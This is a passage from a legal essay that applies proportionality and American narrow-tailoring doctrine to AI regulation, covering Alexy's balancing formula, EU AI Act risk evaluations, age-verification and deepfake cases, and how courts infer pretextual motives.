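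The court's reasoning does not fit easily with the usual definition of necessity, however, under which a measure fails only if a less intrusive alternative would work *equally well*. Keeping records only on people near a suspected plot would almost certainly be less effective than keeping everybody's, because nobody suspected some terrorists beforehand. Under the usual definition, the judges could have objected to the loose rules on access but would have struggled to object to the universal coverage. By requiring limits that would make investigations less effective, they had already begun to weigh the benefit against the burden.

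Canadian courts deal with this more openly. According to the Department of Justice Canada, an alternative doesn't have to achieve the goal to exactly the same degree, but it must do so "in a real and substantial manner". This is a sensible compromise for AI measures, because hardly any narrower rule will reduce risk quite as much as a total ban, so requiring equal effectiveness would favor the ban nearly every time. But the compromise also gives judges more room to decide how much extra risk is tolerable, and a government that says it is preventing mass death can fairly ask why judges should make that decision.

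### Does deference empty the test?

Critics of proportionality sometimes say that judges defer to governments so much that the steps of the test become a formality. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room to decide for themselves what is necessary. If officials only have to say that a measure seemed necessary to them, a pretext will pass the test as easily as a sincere reason.

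The UN Human Rights Committee rejects this kind of deference, at least for restrictions on expression. It says that it decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary and doesn't apply a margin of appreciation. Under the Siracusa Principles, the judgment of national authorities "cannot be accepted as conclusive", even in a public emergency. But the committee can't force a state to comply, so the courts' practice matters more.

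Deference does not always make the proportionality test ineffective, because courts defer more in some cases than in others. Canadian judges defer more when a government has to assess conflicting social science, protect vulnerable groups or regulate a complicated problem. They defer less in criminal cases, where the state is the individual's "singular antagonist". The European Court of Justice gives legislators less discretion when the intrusion is more serious. It reviewed the data directive strictly for that reason, even though the directive's aims included fighting terrorism.

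The worry has more force for AI because measures against dangerous models involve disputed science and complex regulation, which favor deference, and a government may hold the most important evidence in secret. A judge may have no good way to tell whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but she can still find out whether officials asked that question before they acted and which alternatives they considered. Canadian governments should be able to present evidence of why they didn't choose less intrusive measures, and the Department of Justice Canada advises them to start collecting it while they develop a policy, in a form they can make public. If officials have no such record, a judge doesn't need to be an expert on AI to be skeptical. She can also defer to officials about a danger without deferring to them about their own motives.

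### Balancing and Alexy's formula

A measure that reaches the last step has a legitimate aim and no good substitute, but it may still harm rights more than its benefits justify. In Canada, this step almost never decides a case by itself. The Department of Justice Canada lists only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which the Supreme Court found that a law passed every earlier step but failed this one. By contrast, Grimm regards this balancing step as the most decisive part of the test in Germany.

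The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that balancing is more than a judge's gut feeling. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, set out a formula for it. In slightly simpler notation than his, it is:

weight of the right = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The terms marked 1 concern the right that a measure limits, and those marked 2 concern the interest that it protects:

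- *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right. *I*₂ is how seriously the protected interest would suffer if the government did nothing.
- *W*₁ and *W*₂ are how important the right and the interest are in general, apart from this case. Alexy ranks the right to life above a general freedom to do as one likes, for example. If the two are equal, they cancel out.
- *R*₁ and *R*₂ are how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are.

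Alexy rates *I* and *W* as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 for an assumption that is certain, ½ for one that is plausible and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure fails. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the legislature decides.

Suppose a law makes every chatbot refuse detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. Students and researchers lose a good source of information but still have libraries and colleagues, so the interference is moderate (2). The interference is also certain (1). An engineered epidemic would be serious (4). Assume that free expression and public health are equally important in general (1 each), and that the only support for the claim that chatbots would help an attacker is a scenario nobody has tested or refuted (¼). The result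 is (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × ¼) = 2, so the law fails.

Now suppose researchers run a trial in which untrained people with a chatbot do somewhat better at relevant laboratory tasks than people without one. If this makes the assumption plausible (½), the result falls to 1 and legislators may keep the law. If larger trials remove the doubt (1), the result falls to ½ and the law clearly stands. The judgments about the value of free expression and the badness of epidemics are the same in both cases.

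In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) defend a related principle for AI systems that make claims about people. They argue that if the benefit of using such a system depends on an inference, the benefit should count only as far as evidence supports that inference. Their main example is an employer who uses a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job and then treats a low score as proof of laziness. A safety system that flags users as likely attackers needs the same scrutiny. Its flags might accurately predict which users ask alarming questions but be weak evidence of which of them intend harm.

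Alexy's numbers illustrate judgments that somebody has to make and defend, and he didn't think judges should calculate their decisions. Working through the formula can also reveal a judgment that a court has left unstated. In a case about Germany's ban on cannabis, the Constitutional Court treated the evidence that the ban was necessary as only plausible and upheld it anyway. Assuming that liberty and public health had equal weight in general, a serious interference with liberty would have produced a result of at least 4 / (4 × ½) = 2, and the ban would have failed. The court must therefore have regarded the interference as moderate at most.

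The formula's result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Alexy also offers a finer scale with nine grades, whose values double from 1 up to 256, so that extreme interferences count for far more than ordinary ones. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub, for example, rates 256. On this scale the pathogen law's interference might rate 16, the middle of the moderate range, and an epidemic 256. With the weakest evidence the result is then 16 / (256 × ¼) = ¼, and the law stands, although it failed on the three-grade scale with the same evidence. Alexy also allows a finer reliability scale, on which an untested scenario could get a value much lower than ¼, and that might reverse the verdict again. So the formula helps locate disagreements about a catastrophic but poorly evidenced harm, but it can't settle how much weak evidence should count.

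### Is there a common scale?

The Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis rejected the proportionality test. According to *Human Rights in Times of Illiberal Democracies*, he argued that balancing is subjective and that the things being weighed have no common metric. For example, a student's freedom to read about viruses and a stranger's chance of surviving an epidemic can't be measured in the same units. In *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis suggested that judges like proportionality because it eases their worries about their own legitimacy, and concluded that "we are better off without it". If he is right, a judge can uphold a pretext and make the decision look like the result of a calculation.

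Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, groups such arguments together as the "problem of comparability". The lack of a common unit doesn't by itself make comparison impossible. Most people can tell that a broken leg is worse than a missed bus without measuring both on the same scale.

Alexy replies that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution, which requires only a shared point of view and a rough scale. In his example, the German satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. The Constitutional Court thought the first insult did moderate or even light harm, because the magazine had jokingly given several people such labels, including "born Citizen" for the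 country's president. It thought the second was humiliating and did serious harm. The magazine therefore won on the first insult and lost on the second.

This is a good answer to the claim that such comparisons are always arbitrary. It is less convincing in close cases, where judges can disagree about the ratings instead. In the pathogen example with plausible evidence, a judge who rates the loss of information as light gets ½, and one who rates it as serious gets 2. Each can say that she applied the test correctly. Still, they would know that they disagree about the value of the lost answers and not about the risk of an epidemic. Critics of a ruling can dispute that rating, which they couldn't do if the judge had only announced that the law was reasonable.

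Tsakyrakis's objection also weakens some steps of the test more than others. A judge can find that a rule has no basis in law, or that its real aim is to silence critics, without measuring freedom and safety on a common scale. And if a narrower rule would reduce the harm just as much, she can reject the broader one without deciding how much safety would justify a given loss of freedom.

### Tests that regulators can demand

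The EU AI Act is a working example of proportionality in AI regulation. Since August 2025 it has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for *systemic risks*, roughly, risks of large-scale harm. EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask which evaluations a regulator may demand under both rules. The two lead authors work at the European AI Office, which supervises these companies, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

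They adapt the last three steps as follows. An evaluation is *suitable* if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, measure something relevant to the harm, follow sound methods and be able to detect changes in a model's ability. A test on which every new model gets a perfect score can't detect those changes, so an evaluation can stop being suitable as models improve. An evaluation is *necessary* if no other evaluation is less burdensome and at least as informative. The burden includes both the cost and the intrusion on the company's business. An evaluation is *balanced* if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information.

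Their case study concerns criminals who use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three ways to test for this:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which lines of code to look at. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous, but a model that succeeds may still be unable to find flaws by itself.
- BountyBench is closer to the work of real security experts and covers more kinds of tasks, but it takes more effort to set up.
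- CyberGym tests more flaws under more realistic conditions, which makes its results more reliable, and it appears to cost the most.

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might start with the cheap test and require a harder one only if a model passes or shows other signs of danger. This would spare companies with weak models most of the expense. They would also let the regulator consider a company's size, since a test that is proportionate for a large laboratory could be excessive for a small one.

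The comparison makes necessity less demanding than it sounds. All three methods count as necessary because each can provide some level of information more cheaply than the other two. The necessity step rules out wasteful tests but doesn't settle whether a thorough, expensive test is better than a rough, cheap one. Regulators make that choice at the balancing step, which, according to the paper, takes a "normative judgment" and methods that researchers have yet to develop. Regulators also have some discretion at all three steps where the assessment is so complex and technical that a court would be no better placed to make it.

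Their version of necessity also compares evaluations only with each other. A company might argue that it could reduce the same risk without any evaluation, for example by giving only vetted users access to a model's hacking abilities. The regulator could reasonably answer that nobody knows whether such a precaution is needed or sufficient until somebody has tested the model. That answer is persuasive for a first, cheap test but gets weaker with each further test. A regulator who kept demanding the most intrusive tests from a single company after the cheap ones had found nothing would need a better reason.

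## Narrow tailoring and less restrictive means in American law

American judges ask many of the same questions about speech restrictions as courts that use a proportionality test, but they don't put every measure through the same steps. They first choose a *level of scrutiny*, which fixes how good the government's reason must be and how closely the measure must fit it. Justice Clarence Thomas set out the three levels in the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornography sites:

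| Level | Where judges use it | Purpose required | Fit required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that target protected speech for its content | Compelling | The least restrictive means of achieving the purpose |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws that ignore content, or that burden protected speech only incidentally | Important, and unrelated to suppressing speech | Not substantially more burden on speech than necessary |
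| Rational-basis review | Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as fraud, or that affect no fundamental right | Legitimate | Any conceivable facts that would make the law rational |

A law against chatbots that criticize vaccines would get strict scrutiny. A cap on how many messages any bot may post in an hour would get intermediate scrutiny, and a ban on defrauding people with a chatbot would get rational-basis review. The level of scrutiny is harder to predict for laws that mainly regulate conduct. The Supreme Court has sometimes given them intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A rule that AI companies must protect their models from theft would probably be a law of this kind.

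These examples assume that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which American courts have not settled. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a Florida mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. If other judges decide that chatbot output isn't protected, many AI safety rules will face only the weakest review.

Rational-basis review is nearly useless for detecting a pretext. A judge who applies it upholds a law if she can think of a good reason for it, whether or not anyone acted on that reason. Justice Thomas refused to apply such a lenient standard in *Paxton*, and the Court's official summary says that intermediate scrutiny helps stop legislatures from disguising "efforts to suppress fundamental rights".

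### Restricting too much and too little

A law is *overinclusive* if it restricts conduct that doesn't cause the stated harm, and *underinclusive* if it doesn't restrict other conduct that causes the same harm. A 2005 California law was both. It banned selling or renting violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Justice Antonin Scalia applied strict scrutiny to it in his opinion for the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

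California's law was underinclusive for one of its purposes, protecting children from violent entertainment. The state relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson, who had admitted that violent games affected children about as much as violent television did, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these other media. The law also let a child have any violent game that a parent, aunt or uncle approved, and shops didn't have to verify the relationship.

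California's other purpose was to help parents control what their children played. The law was overinclusive for that purpose because it restricted some children whose parents didn't mind.

Scalia was also unimpressed by the evidence of harm, most of which showed only correlation. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Scalia wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state had to prove its case.

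A ban on chatbots that teach lock-picking would look underinclusive in the same way if books and videos could still teach it. Legislators might reply that a chatbot can do something a book can't, such as telling a beginner what he just did wrong. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that California's law was invalid but warned his colleagues not to "jump to the conclusion" that a new technology is just like an older one. Assuming a difference would be equally hasty, and researchers can test for one by giving some beginners a chatbot and others a search engine.

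Legislators seldom deal with a whole problem at once, and a judge could misuse *Brown* to strike down a law just because it covers only part of one. The Supreme Court gave the standard reply in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who had sent a fundraising letter, pointed out that Florida still let a candidate's committee ask for the same money and let the candidate thank the donors. Chief Justice John Roberts called underinclusiveness a "red flag" but held that a state "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". Florida had restricted the conduct most likely to damage trust in judges, the rule applied to all candidates without exceptions, and Roberts saw no sign of a pretext.

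Under this reasoning, a law may cover only the most capable AI models if those are the most dangerous ones, but it may not exempt a company's models because the governor favors that company.

Alito called Florida's rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag", but the Court upheld it. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017) notes that this was only the third time the Court had upheld a law under strict scrutiny in a free-speech case. The critics have a point about the kind of harm involved, since Roberts conceded that public confidence in judges is hard to define or document, and the Court held that perfect tailoring is impossible for an interest that intangible. A government could defend a badly fitting AI law in the same way by citing "public trust in AI".

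### Filters or age checks

A law can have a legitimate goal and still restrict more than it has to. Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act in 1998 to keep minors away from online pornography. People who posted material "harmful to minors" for commercial purposes risked a $50,000 fine and six months in prison, though they had a defense if they checked visitors' ages, for example by credit card. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five Supreme Court justices kept the law on hold because families could install filtering software instead.

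Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that once challengers propose a plausible and less restrictive alternative, the government has to prove that the alternative would be less effective than the law. Showing that the alternative has flaws or that the law does some good isn't enough.

Filters restricted less speech because adults without children could read what they liked without identifying themselves, and parents could turn the filter off. Kennedy thought they might also work better. The law did not keep minors from harmful material from overseas, which one witness had estimated at 40% of the total. A commission that Congress had created scored two kinds of filter at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, compared with 5.9 and 5.5 for two kinds of age check.

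Justice Stephen Breyer objected that Kennedy should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks, since families could already buy filters and children were still finding pornography. Filters let some pornography through, blocked innocent pages, cost about $40 and did nothing for a child at a friend's house. Kennedy replied that Congress could do much more to promote filters, so they were not just the status quo. He added that any restriction could pass if it only had to improve a little on existing rules.

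The legal scholar Eugene Volokh sided with Breyer on this point in *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), though he wasn't sure Breyer was right about the outcome. Two safeguards will usually protect children better than one. Volokh thought it might be right to give up some protection for the sake of free speech, but he thought the majority was wrong to suggest that nobody was giving any up.

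Volokh is right about this, and the same confusion could easily arise with AI. Suppose a government wants identity checks for anyone who asks a chatbot about pathogens. Critics say that companies should train their models to refuse dangerous questions instead, but many companies already do. It would be fairer to measure how much the checks would add to everything the government could reasonably do without them, including paying for better refusals. This keeps Kennedy's point, because the government can't ignore alternatives it hasn't tried, and Breyer's, because it measures what the checks contribute.

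### Trying the alternatives

In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts told the Supreme Court that it had tried alternatives to its law keeping most people out of a 35-foot zone around the entrances of abortion clinics. Eleanor McCullen wanted to talk quietly to women on their way in, but the law forced her to raise her voice from the edge of the zone. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, so the state did not have to choose the least restrictive means. It did have to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier".

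Massachusetts couldn't show this. It said it had tried prosecuting people who blocked the entrances, but it could not name one prosecution in at least 17 years. The latest court orders it cited against protesters were from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the law created zones at every clinic in the state. The state also hadn't shown that it considered methods that worked elsewhere. A police captain had told legislators that fixed zones would "make our job so much easier". Roberts agreed that they would, but found that easier policing wasn't enough to justify the law.

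The Court had earlier upheld 100-foot zones around polling places, but Roberts explained that voter intimidation is hard to detect, while a person blocking a clinic's door is easy to notice. The state in the earlier case also generally kept police away from the polls.

This may be the most practical American test for AI measures, because a judge can ask which existing laws prosecutors have used and what other states do. But some AI risks resemble voter intimidation. A person who plans a poisoning with a chatbot does so in private, and a prosecution afterwards doesn't help the victim. Governments therefore have a better case for preventive rules against poisoning than against, say, AI-written insults that everyone can see.

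### How much effectiveness may an alternative lose?

Suppose some users of a chatbot are trying to write malware. Rule A requires a million users to upload identity documents and stops 1,000 harmful users. Rule B requires documents only from the 50,000 users who ask for hacking tools and stops 950 harmful users.

| | Rule A | Rule B | What A adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users burdened | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
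| Harmful users stopped | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Innocent users burdened | 999,000 | 49,050 | 949,950 |
| Innocent users burdened per harmful user stopped | 999 | about 52 | about 19,000 |

Under Kennedy's test, a speech restriction fails only if an alternative is "at least as effective". Read literally, the test rules out Rule B because that rule stops only 950 harmful users, while Rule A stops 1,000. Rule A then counts as the least restrictive means, even though stopping the extra 50 burdens about 950,000 more innocent people.

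In *Brown*, Breyer noted that about 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated for older players, despite the industry's voluntary ratings. He thought this gap was serious enough to justify the law. Scalia answered that a government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of success. A judge could likewise find no compelling interest in closing Rule B's 5% shortfall.

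But no fixed allowance, whether 5% or 20%, can be right for every harm. Rule A is worth its extra burden only if stopping 50 more harmful users outweighs burdening 949,950 more innocent ones, so the harm done by each harmful user who gets through must be more than about 19,000 times the burden on each innocent user. If uploading documents takes each person ten minutes, 19,000 people lose about 3,200 hours. Malware that wastes a few hundred hours of its victims' time wouldn't justify Rule A. Malware that shuts down a hospital might, and if each missed user would kill somebody, Rule A would clearly be worth ten minutes of everyone's time. The burden may be much worse than ten minutes if some people's documents leak or some people stop using the chatbot.

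Rule A's average of 999 innocent people per catch makes it look far better than it is, because Rule B would stop most of the people it catches anyway. Judges should compare the two rules by what A adds. They should also ask whether the government could catch some of the remaining 50 another way, such as by investigating accounts that try to evade Rule B.

Governments rarely know such numbers, but they bear the burden of proof. In *Ashcroft*, the government lost because nobody had given the trial court evidence of how often filters failed. A government that had measured Rule B carefully could win by proving that the rule misses 50 people. Rewarding governments for measuring is sensible, but a small shortfall shouldn't decide the case just because somebody measured it precisely.

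### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings made with software.

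One of them, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, if the content was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. It allowed labeled parody, but the label had to be as large as the largest other text, and Kohls said it would fill his whole screen. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes that users reported.

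Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He applied strict scrutiny because the law targeted speech for its content. He accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections but found that California had less restrictive ways to respond. People can answer a fake with speech of their own, and anyone it harms can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. In August 2025 Mendez ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

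AB 2839 was clearly overinclusive. It covered parody, and it applied to content that was likely to hurt a candidate even if it misled no voters. Mendez's alternatives are less convincing for a fake that appears the night before a vote, because there may be no time to answer it and a defamation suit can take years. California could have written a narrower law for that problem, perhaps one limited to the last few days of a campaign or to fakes about where and when to vote.

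Newsom's post is some evidence that he wanted to suppress a particular joke, but Kohls could win on fit alone.

### Age checks after Paxton

The law in *Paxton*, which Texas passed in 2023, requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The site must use government identification or transaction records. A site that doesn't comply can owe up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access. At least 21 other states have similar laws.

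Each court that heard the case chose a different level of scrutiny. The trial judge, David Ezra, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, as Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* reports. One was to encourage parents to install filters. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and upheld the age checks. Six Supreme Court justices chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld them too. Thomas's argument for that level ran roughly as follows:

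1. A state may stop minors from seeing material that is obscene for them.
2. This power includes the ordinary ways of enforcing it, and proof of age is an ordinary requirement for buying alcohol or a gun.
3. Adults therefore have a right to see the material, but no right to see it without proving their age.
4. The burden on adults is incidental to a restriction on minors, so strict scrutiny doesn't apply.

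After the fourth step, the availability of filters no longer mattered much. The federal law in *Ashcroft* had failed because filters were a less restrictive option, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a state to choose the least restrictive means.

The third step is the doubtful one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the law impedes adults' access to protected speech because of its content (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). That is the usual reason for applying strict scrutiny. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* accuses the majority of breaking with earlier rulings. Thomas distinguished those rulings by saying that the earlier laws had banned the speech for adults as well. This is hard to accept for the law in *Ashcroft*, which gave websites a defense if they checked ages.

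Thomas also thought that strict scrutiny works only if it is almost always fatal to a law, and he worried that it might therefore endanger even the age checks in shops. But *Williams-Yulee* had quoted an earlier assurance that strict scrutiny is not "fatal in fact". If that is right, the Court could have required Texas to prove that filters protect children less well than age checks do, and Texas might have succeeded.

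### Age checks for chatbots

*Paxton* would help a state defend age checks for chatbots that produce pornography. It would help much less with age checks for AI companions in general, because most of what a companion tells a teenager isn't obscene. Under *Brown*, a state has no "free-floating power" to restrict the ideas that children encounter. Supporters of age checks could answer that they want to regulate a product that simulates a relationship, rather than the ideas it expresses. If judges agree, they may apply intermediate scrutiny or a lower standard to the checks.

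California has tried a less restrictive approach. SB 243, in force since January 2026, doesn't require age checks. Companies must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent the companion from producing sexually explicit images and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

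The GUARD Act would go much further by banning minors from AI companions and requiring companies to check every user's age. SB 243 is an obvious alternative, but it has a large gap, since a 13-year-old who says he is 20 may get none of the protections for minors. The GUARD Act would identify more of these children, but companies would have to check every adult too. This is the same choice as the one between Rule A and Rule B, except that here nobody knows the numbers.

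An intermediate option is to estimate users' ages. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would do this for ChatGPT based on how people use it, and would ask for identification in some cases. If such estimates work well, they could spare most adults an identification check. Under *McCullen*, Congress should at least be able to show that it considered this option and looked at California's results.

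The evidence of harm is serious but incomplete. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion. His mother brought the lawsuit that came before Judge Conway. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion.

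These cases show that something can go terribly wrong, but not how often AI companions harm teenagers or how often they help lonely ones. That could be a problem for the GUARD Act under strict scrutiny, because in *Brown* Scalia rejected studies that showed only correlation. California had argued that its legislature could make a prediction from competing studies, but Scalia replied that the precedent for this involved intermediate scrutiny. The level of scrutiny therefore affects how much the child-safety evidence has to prove, as well as how closely the law has to fit its purpose.

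The bill's final text might not cover ChatGPT, the product that Raine's parents blame, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot and the committee narrowed the bill to companions. That would make the bill underinclusive. Its sponsors could answer, as Roberts did for Florida, that they may start where the danger is greatest, but they would need evidence that companions are more dangerous. The narrowing also reduced the bill's burden on adults. A legislature that fixes overinclusiveness will often make its law more underinclusive, and judges shouldn't treat every such compromise as a sign of bad faith.

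The main objection to age checks is that they end anonymity. In *Ashcroft*, Kennedy favored filters partly because they didn't require adults to identify themselves, while Breyer considered the burden of age checks modest. The burden is probably heavier for chatbots than for pornography sites, because people tell companions about their marriages, illnesses and fears, and an identity document could connect all of this to a name. The documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked an outside contractor might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, some of which had been submitted to prove age.

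How much privacy people lose depends partly on how the law is written. An outside service could check a document, tell the chatbot company only that the user is an adult, and delete the document immediately. This would keep out about as many children as having the company store everyone's passport. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a government that insisted on stored passports would need a reason for the extra burden, and easier enforcement was not a sufficient reason when Massachusetts offered it.

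## How courts infer a hidden purpose

Tests of fit miss some pretexts and do little to restrain officials with very broad legal discretion. In those cases, a challenger has to prove the motive itself. Officials rarely admit to an improper motive, so judges usually infer it from the circumstances. American judges take their list of relevant circumstances from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977).

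Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, had about 64,000 residents in 1970, of whom 27 were black. A nonprofit developer wanted to build federally subsidized housing there, and the subsidy required it to market the homes so that they would be racially integrated. The village allowed only single-family houses on the site, so the developer asked it to change the zoning. The village board refused by six votes to one in September 1971, and the developer sued for racial discrimination.

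Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Court, held that the developer had to prove a discriminatory purpose, not just a racially unequal effect. The developer only had to show that race was "a motivating factor", not the sole or main one, because officials with broad responsibilities almost never act on a single concern.

### The kinds of evidence

Powell started with the effects of a measure. If it burdens one group much more than others, the officials who adopted it may have intended that. Occasionally, nothing but intent could explain the pattern. In 1957 Alabama changed the boundary of the city of Tuskegee from a square to a 28-sided shape. The change removed all but four or five of the city's 400 black voters and no white voters. But most unequal effects have innocent causes, because nearly every rule burdens some people more than others. A safety rule for frontier models will burden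 only a handful of companies, which are also the ones most likely to have quarreled with the government.

The *historical background* matters because officials who have repeatedly acted for a bad purpose may well do so again. But officials change, and even an agency with a bad record can face a real danger. Powell added that a clean record doesn't excuse a single discriminatory act.

Powell illustrated how the *sequence of events* could matter by imagining that the village had always allowed apartments on the site and suddenly banned them when it learned of the developer's plans. That would be "a far different case", because concerns about zoning would have applied just as much the month before. Suspicious timing can also have an innocent explanation, since the event that angered officials may also have revealed the danger. If a company releases a new model and attacks its regulator in the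 same week, an order a few days later could be a response to either. And a company that criticizes its regulator every week can claim that any order came right after criticism.

*Departures from normal procedure* are suspicious because officials who have already chosen a result have reason to skip the steps at which somebody might stop them. But honest officials also skip steps in an emergency, and a departure means little unless the court knows what the normal procedure is. Powell found it "curious" that nobody asked Arlington Heights' planner for his opinion on the rezoning, but the developer hadn't shown what part the planner usually played. This problem will often come up with AI, because many regulators are new or are using a power for the first time.

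Officials can also depart from their usual *substantive* standards. Powell cited Lawton, Oklahoma, which refused to rezone a former school site for low-income housing. All the land around the site already had the zoning the developers wanted, and the city's current and former planning directors saw no zoning reason to refuse. An AI agency would look similarly suspicious if it normally approved any model that scored low on a hacking test, then blocked a critic's model that also scored low. The agency might have discovered a danger that its test misses, but then it should apply the new standard to the next company too.

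*Contemporaneous statements* are the most direct evidence, because they come from the decision-makers, who may not yet have expected a lawsuit. But people boast and play to an audience, and one member of a board may not speak for the others. It also matters who made the statement. Some residents who opposed the housing at public hearings may have been hostile to minorities, but the trial judge found that this hostility didn't motivate the board. A lobbyist's email about an AI bill is likewise evidence of what the lobbyist wanted. Judges seldom make officials testify about their motives. Powell considered such testimony a serious intrusion into the other branches of government.

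The village won, even though its refusal arguably fell harder on minorities, who made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the people whose incomes qualified them for the housing. The village had reserved the area for single-family houses since 1959, and its planning commission had held two extra hearings, partly to help the developer. According to the minutes, officials talked almost entirely about zoning. The village also had a policy of allowing apartments mainly as a buffer between houses and businesses, and it had turned down other projects under that policy.

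The minutes are the weakest part of this evidence, since board members knew that outsiders could read them. The buffer policy is much stronger evidence. The village adopted it in 1962, nine years before the decision, so it probably wasn't invented to disguise the board's motive.

### Who has to prove what would have happened

Proving that a bad motive played a part isn't enough to prove pretext, because the officials might have done the same thing anyway. Justice William Rehnquist addressed this problem for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), decided the same day as *Arlington Heights*.

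Doyle was an Ohio teacher without tenure. He had argued with a colleague, who slapped him, and with cafeteria workers over how much spaghetti they gave him. He had sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. In February 1971 his principal sent teachers a memo about how they should dress, and Doyle called a radio station about it, which reported the dress code as news. About a month later the superintendent recommended not rehiring him, and the school board agreed. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent cited both the call and the gesture.

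The lower courts ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call was protected speech and had played a "substantial part" in the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. Rehnquist worried that a teacher about to lose his job could save it by calling a radio station. He thought speaking out should leave Doyle neither worse nor better off. He therefore divided the burden of proof between employee and employer, as Judge Lin later did between Anthropic and the government. Once Doyle had shown that protected speech was a motivating factor, the board had to show that it would probably have made the same decision without it.

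The board's burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If a judge thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that Doyle would have lost his job anyway, the board loses. It makes sense to put this risk on the officials because they know their own priorities and keep the records. They also acted partly on a bad motive, which is why the court has to guess what they would have done without it.

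The best proof would be how the board treated other teachers. Its case would be strong if one of the nine others it let go at the same time had done nothing worse than make an obscene gesture, and weak if it had kept teachers who did the same. Similarly, if a regulator suspended a critic's chatbot after a bad hacking test, its own explanation shouldn't count for much, but it could point to other chatbots it had suspended for similar results, or to a draft order written before the criticism.

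### A reason found after the decision

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts predicted that many immigrants would refuse to answer and that the census would miss about 6.5 million people, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

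In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts could draw on more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, plus evidence that the trial judge had ordered the government to produce. They revealed roughly this sequence:

1. Ross began trying to add the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights.
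2. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale".
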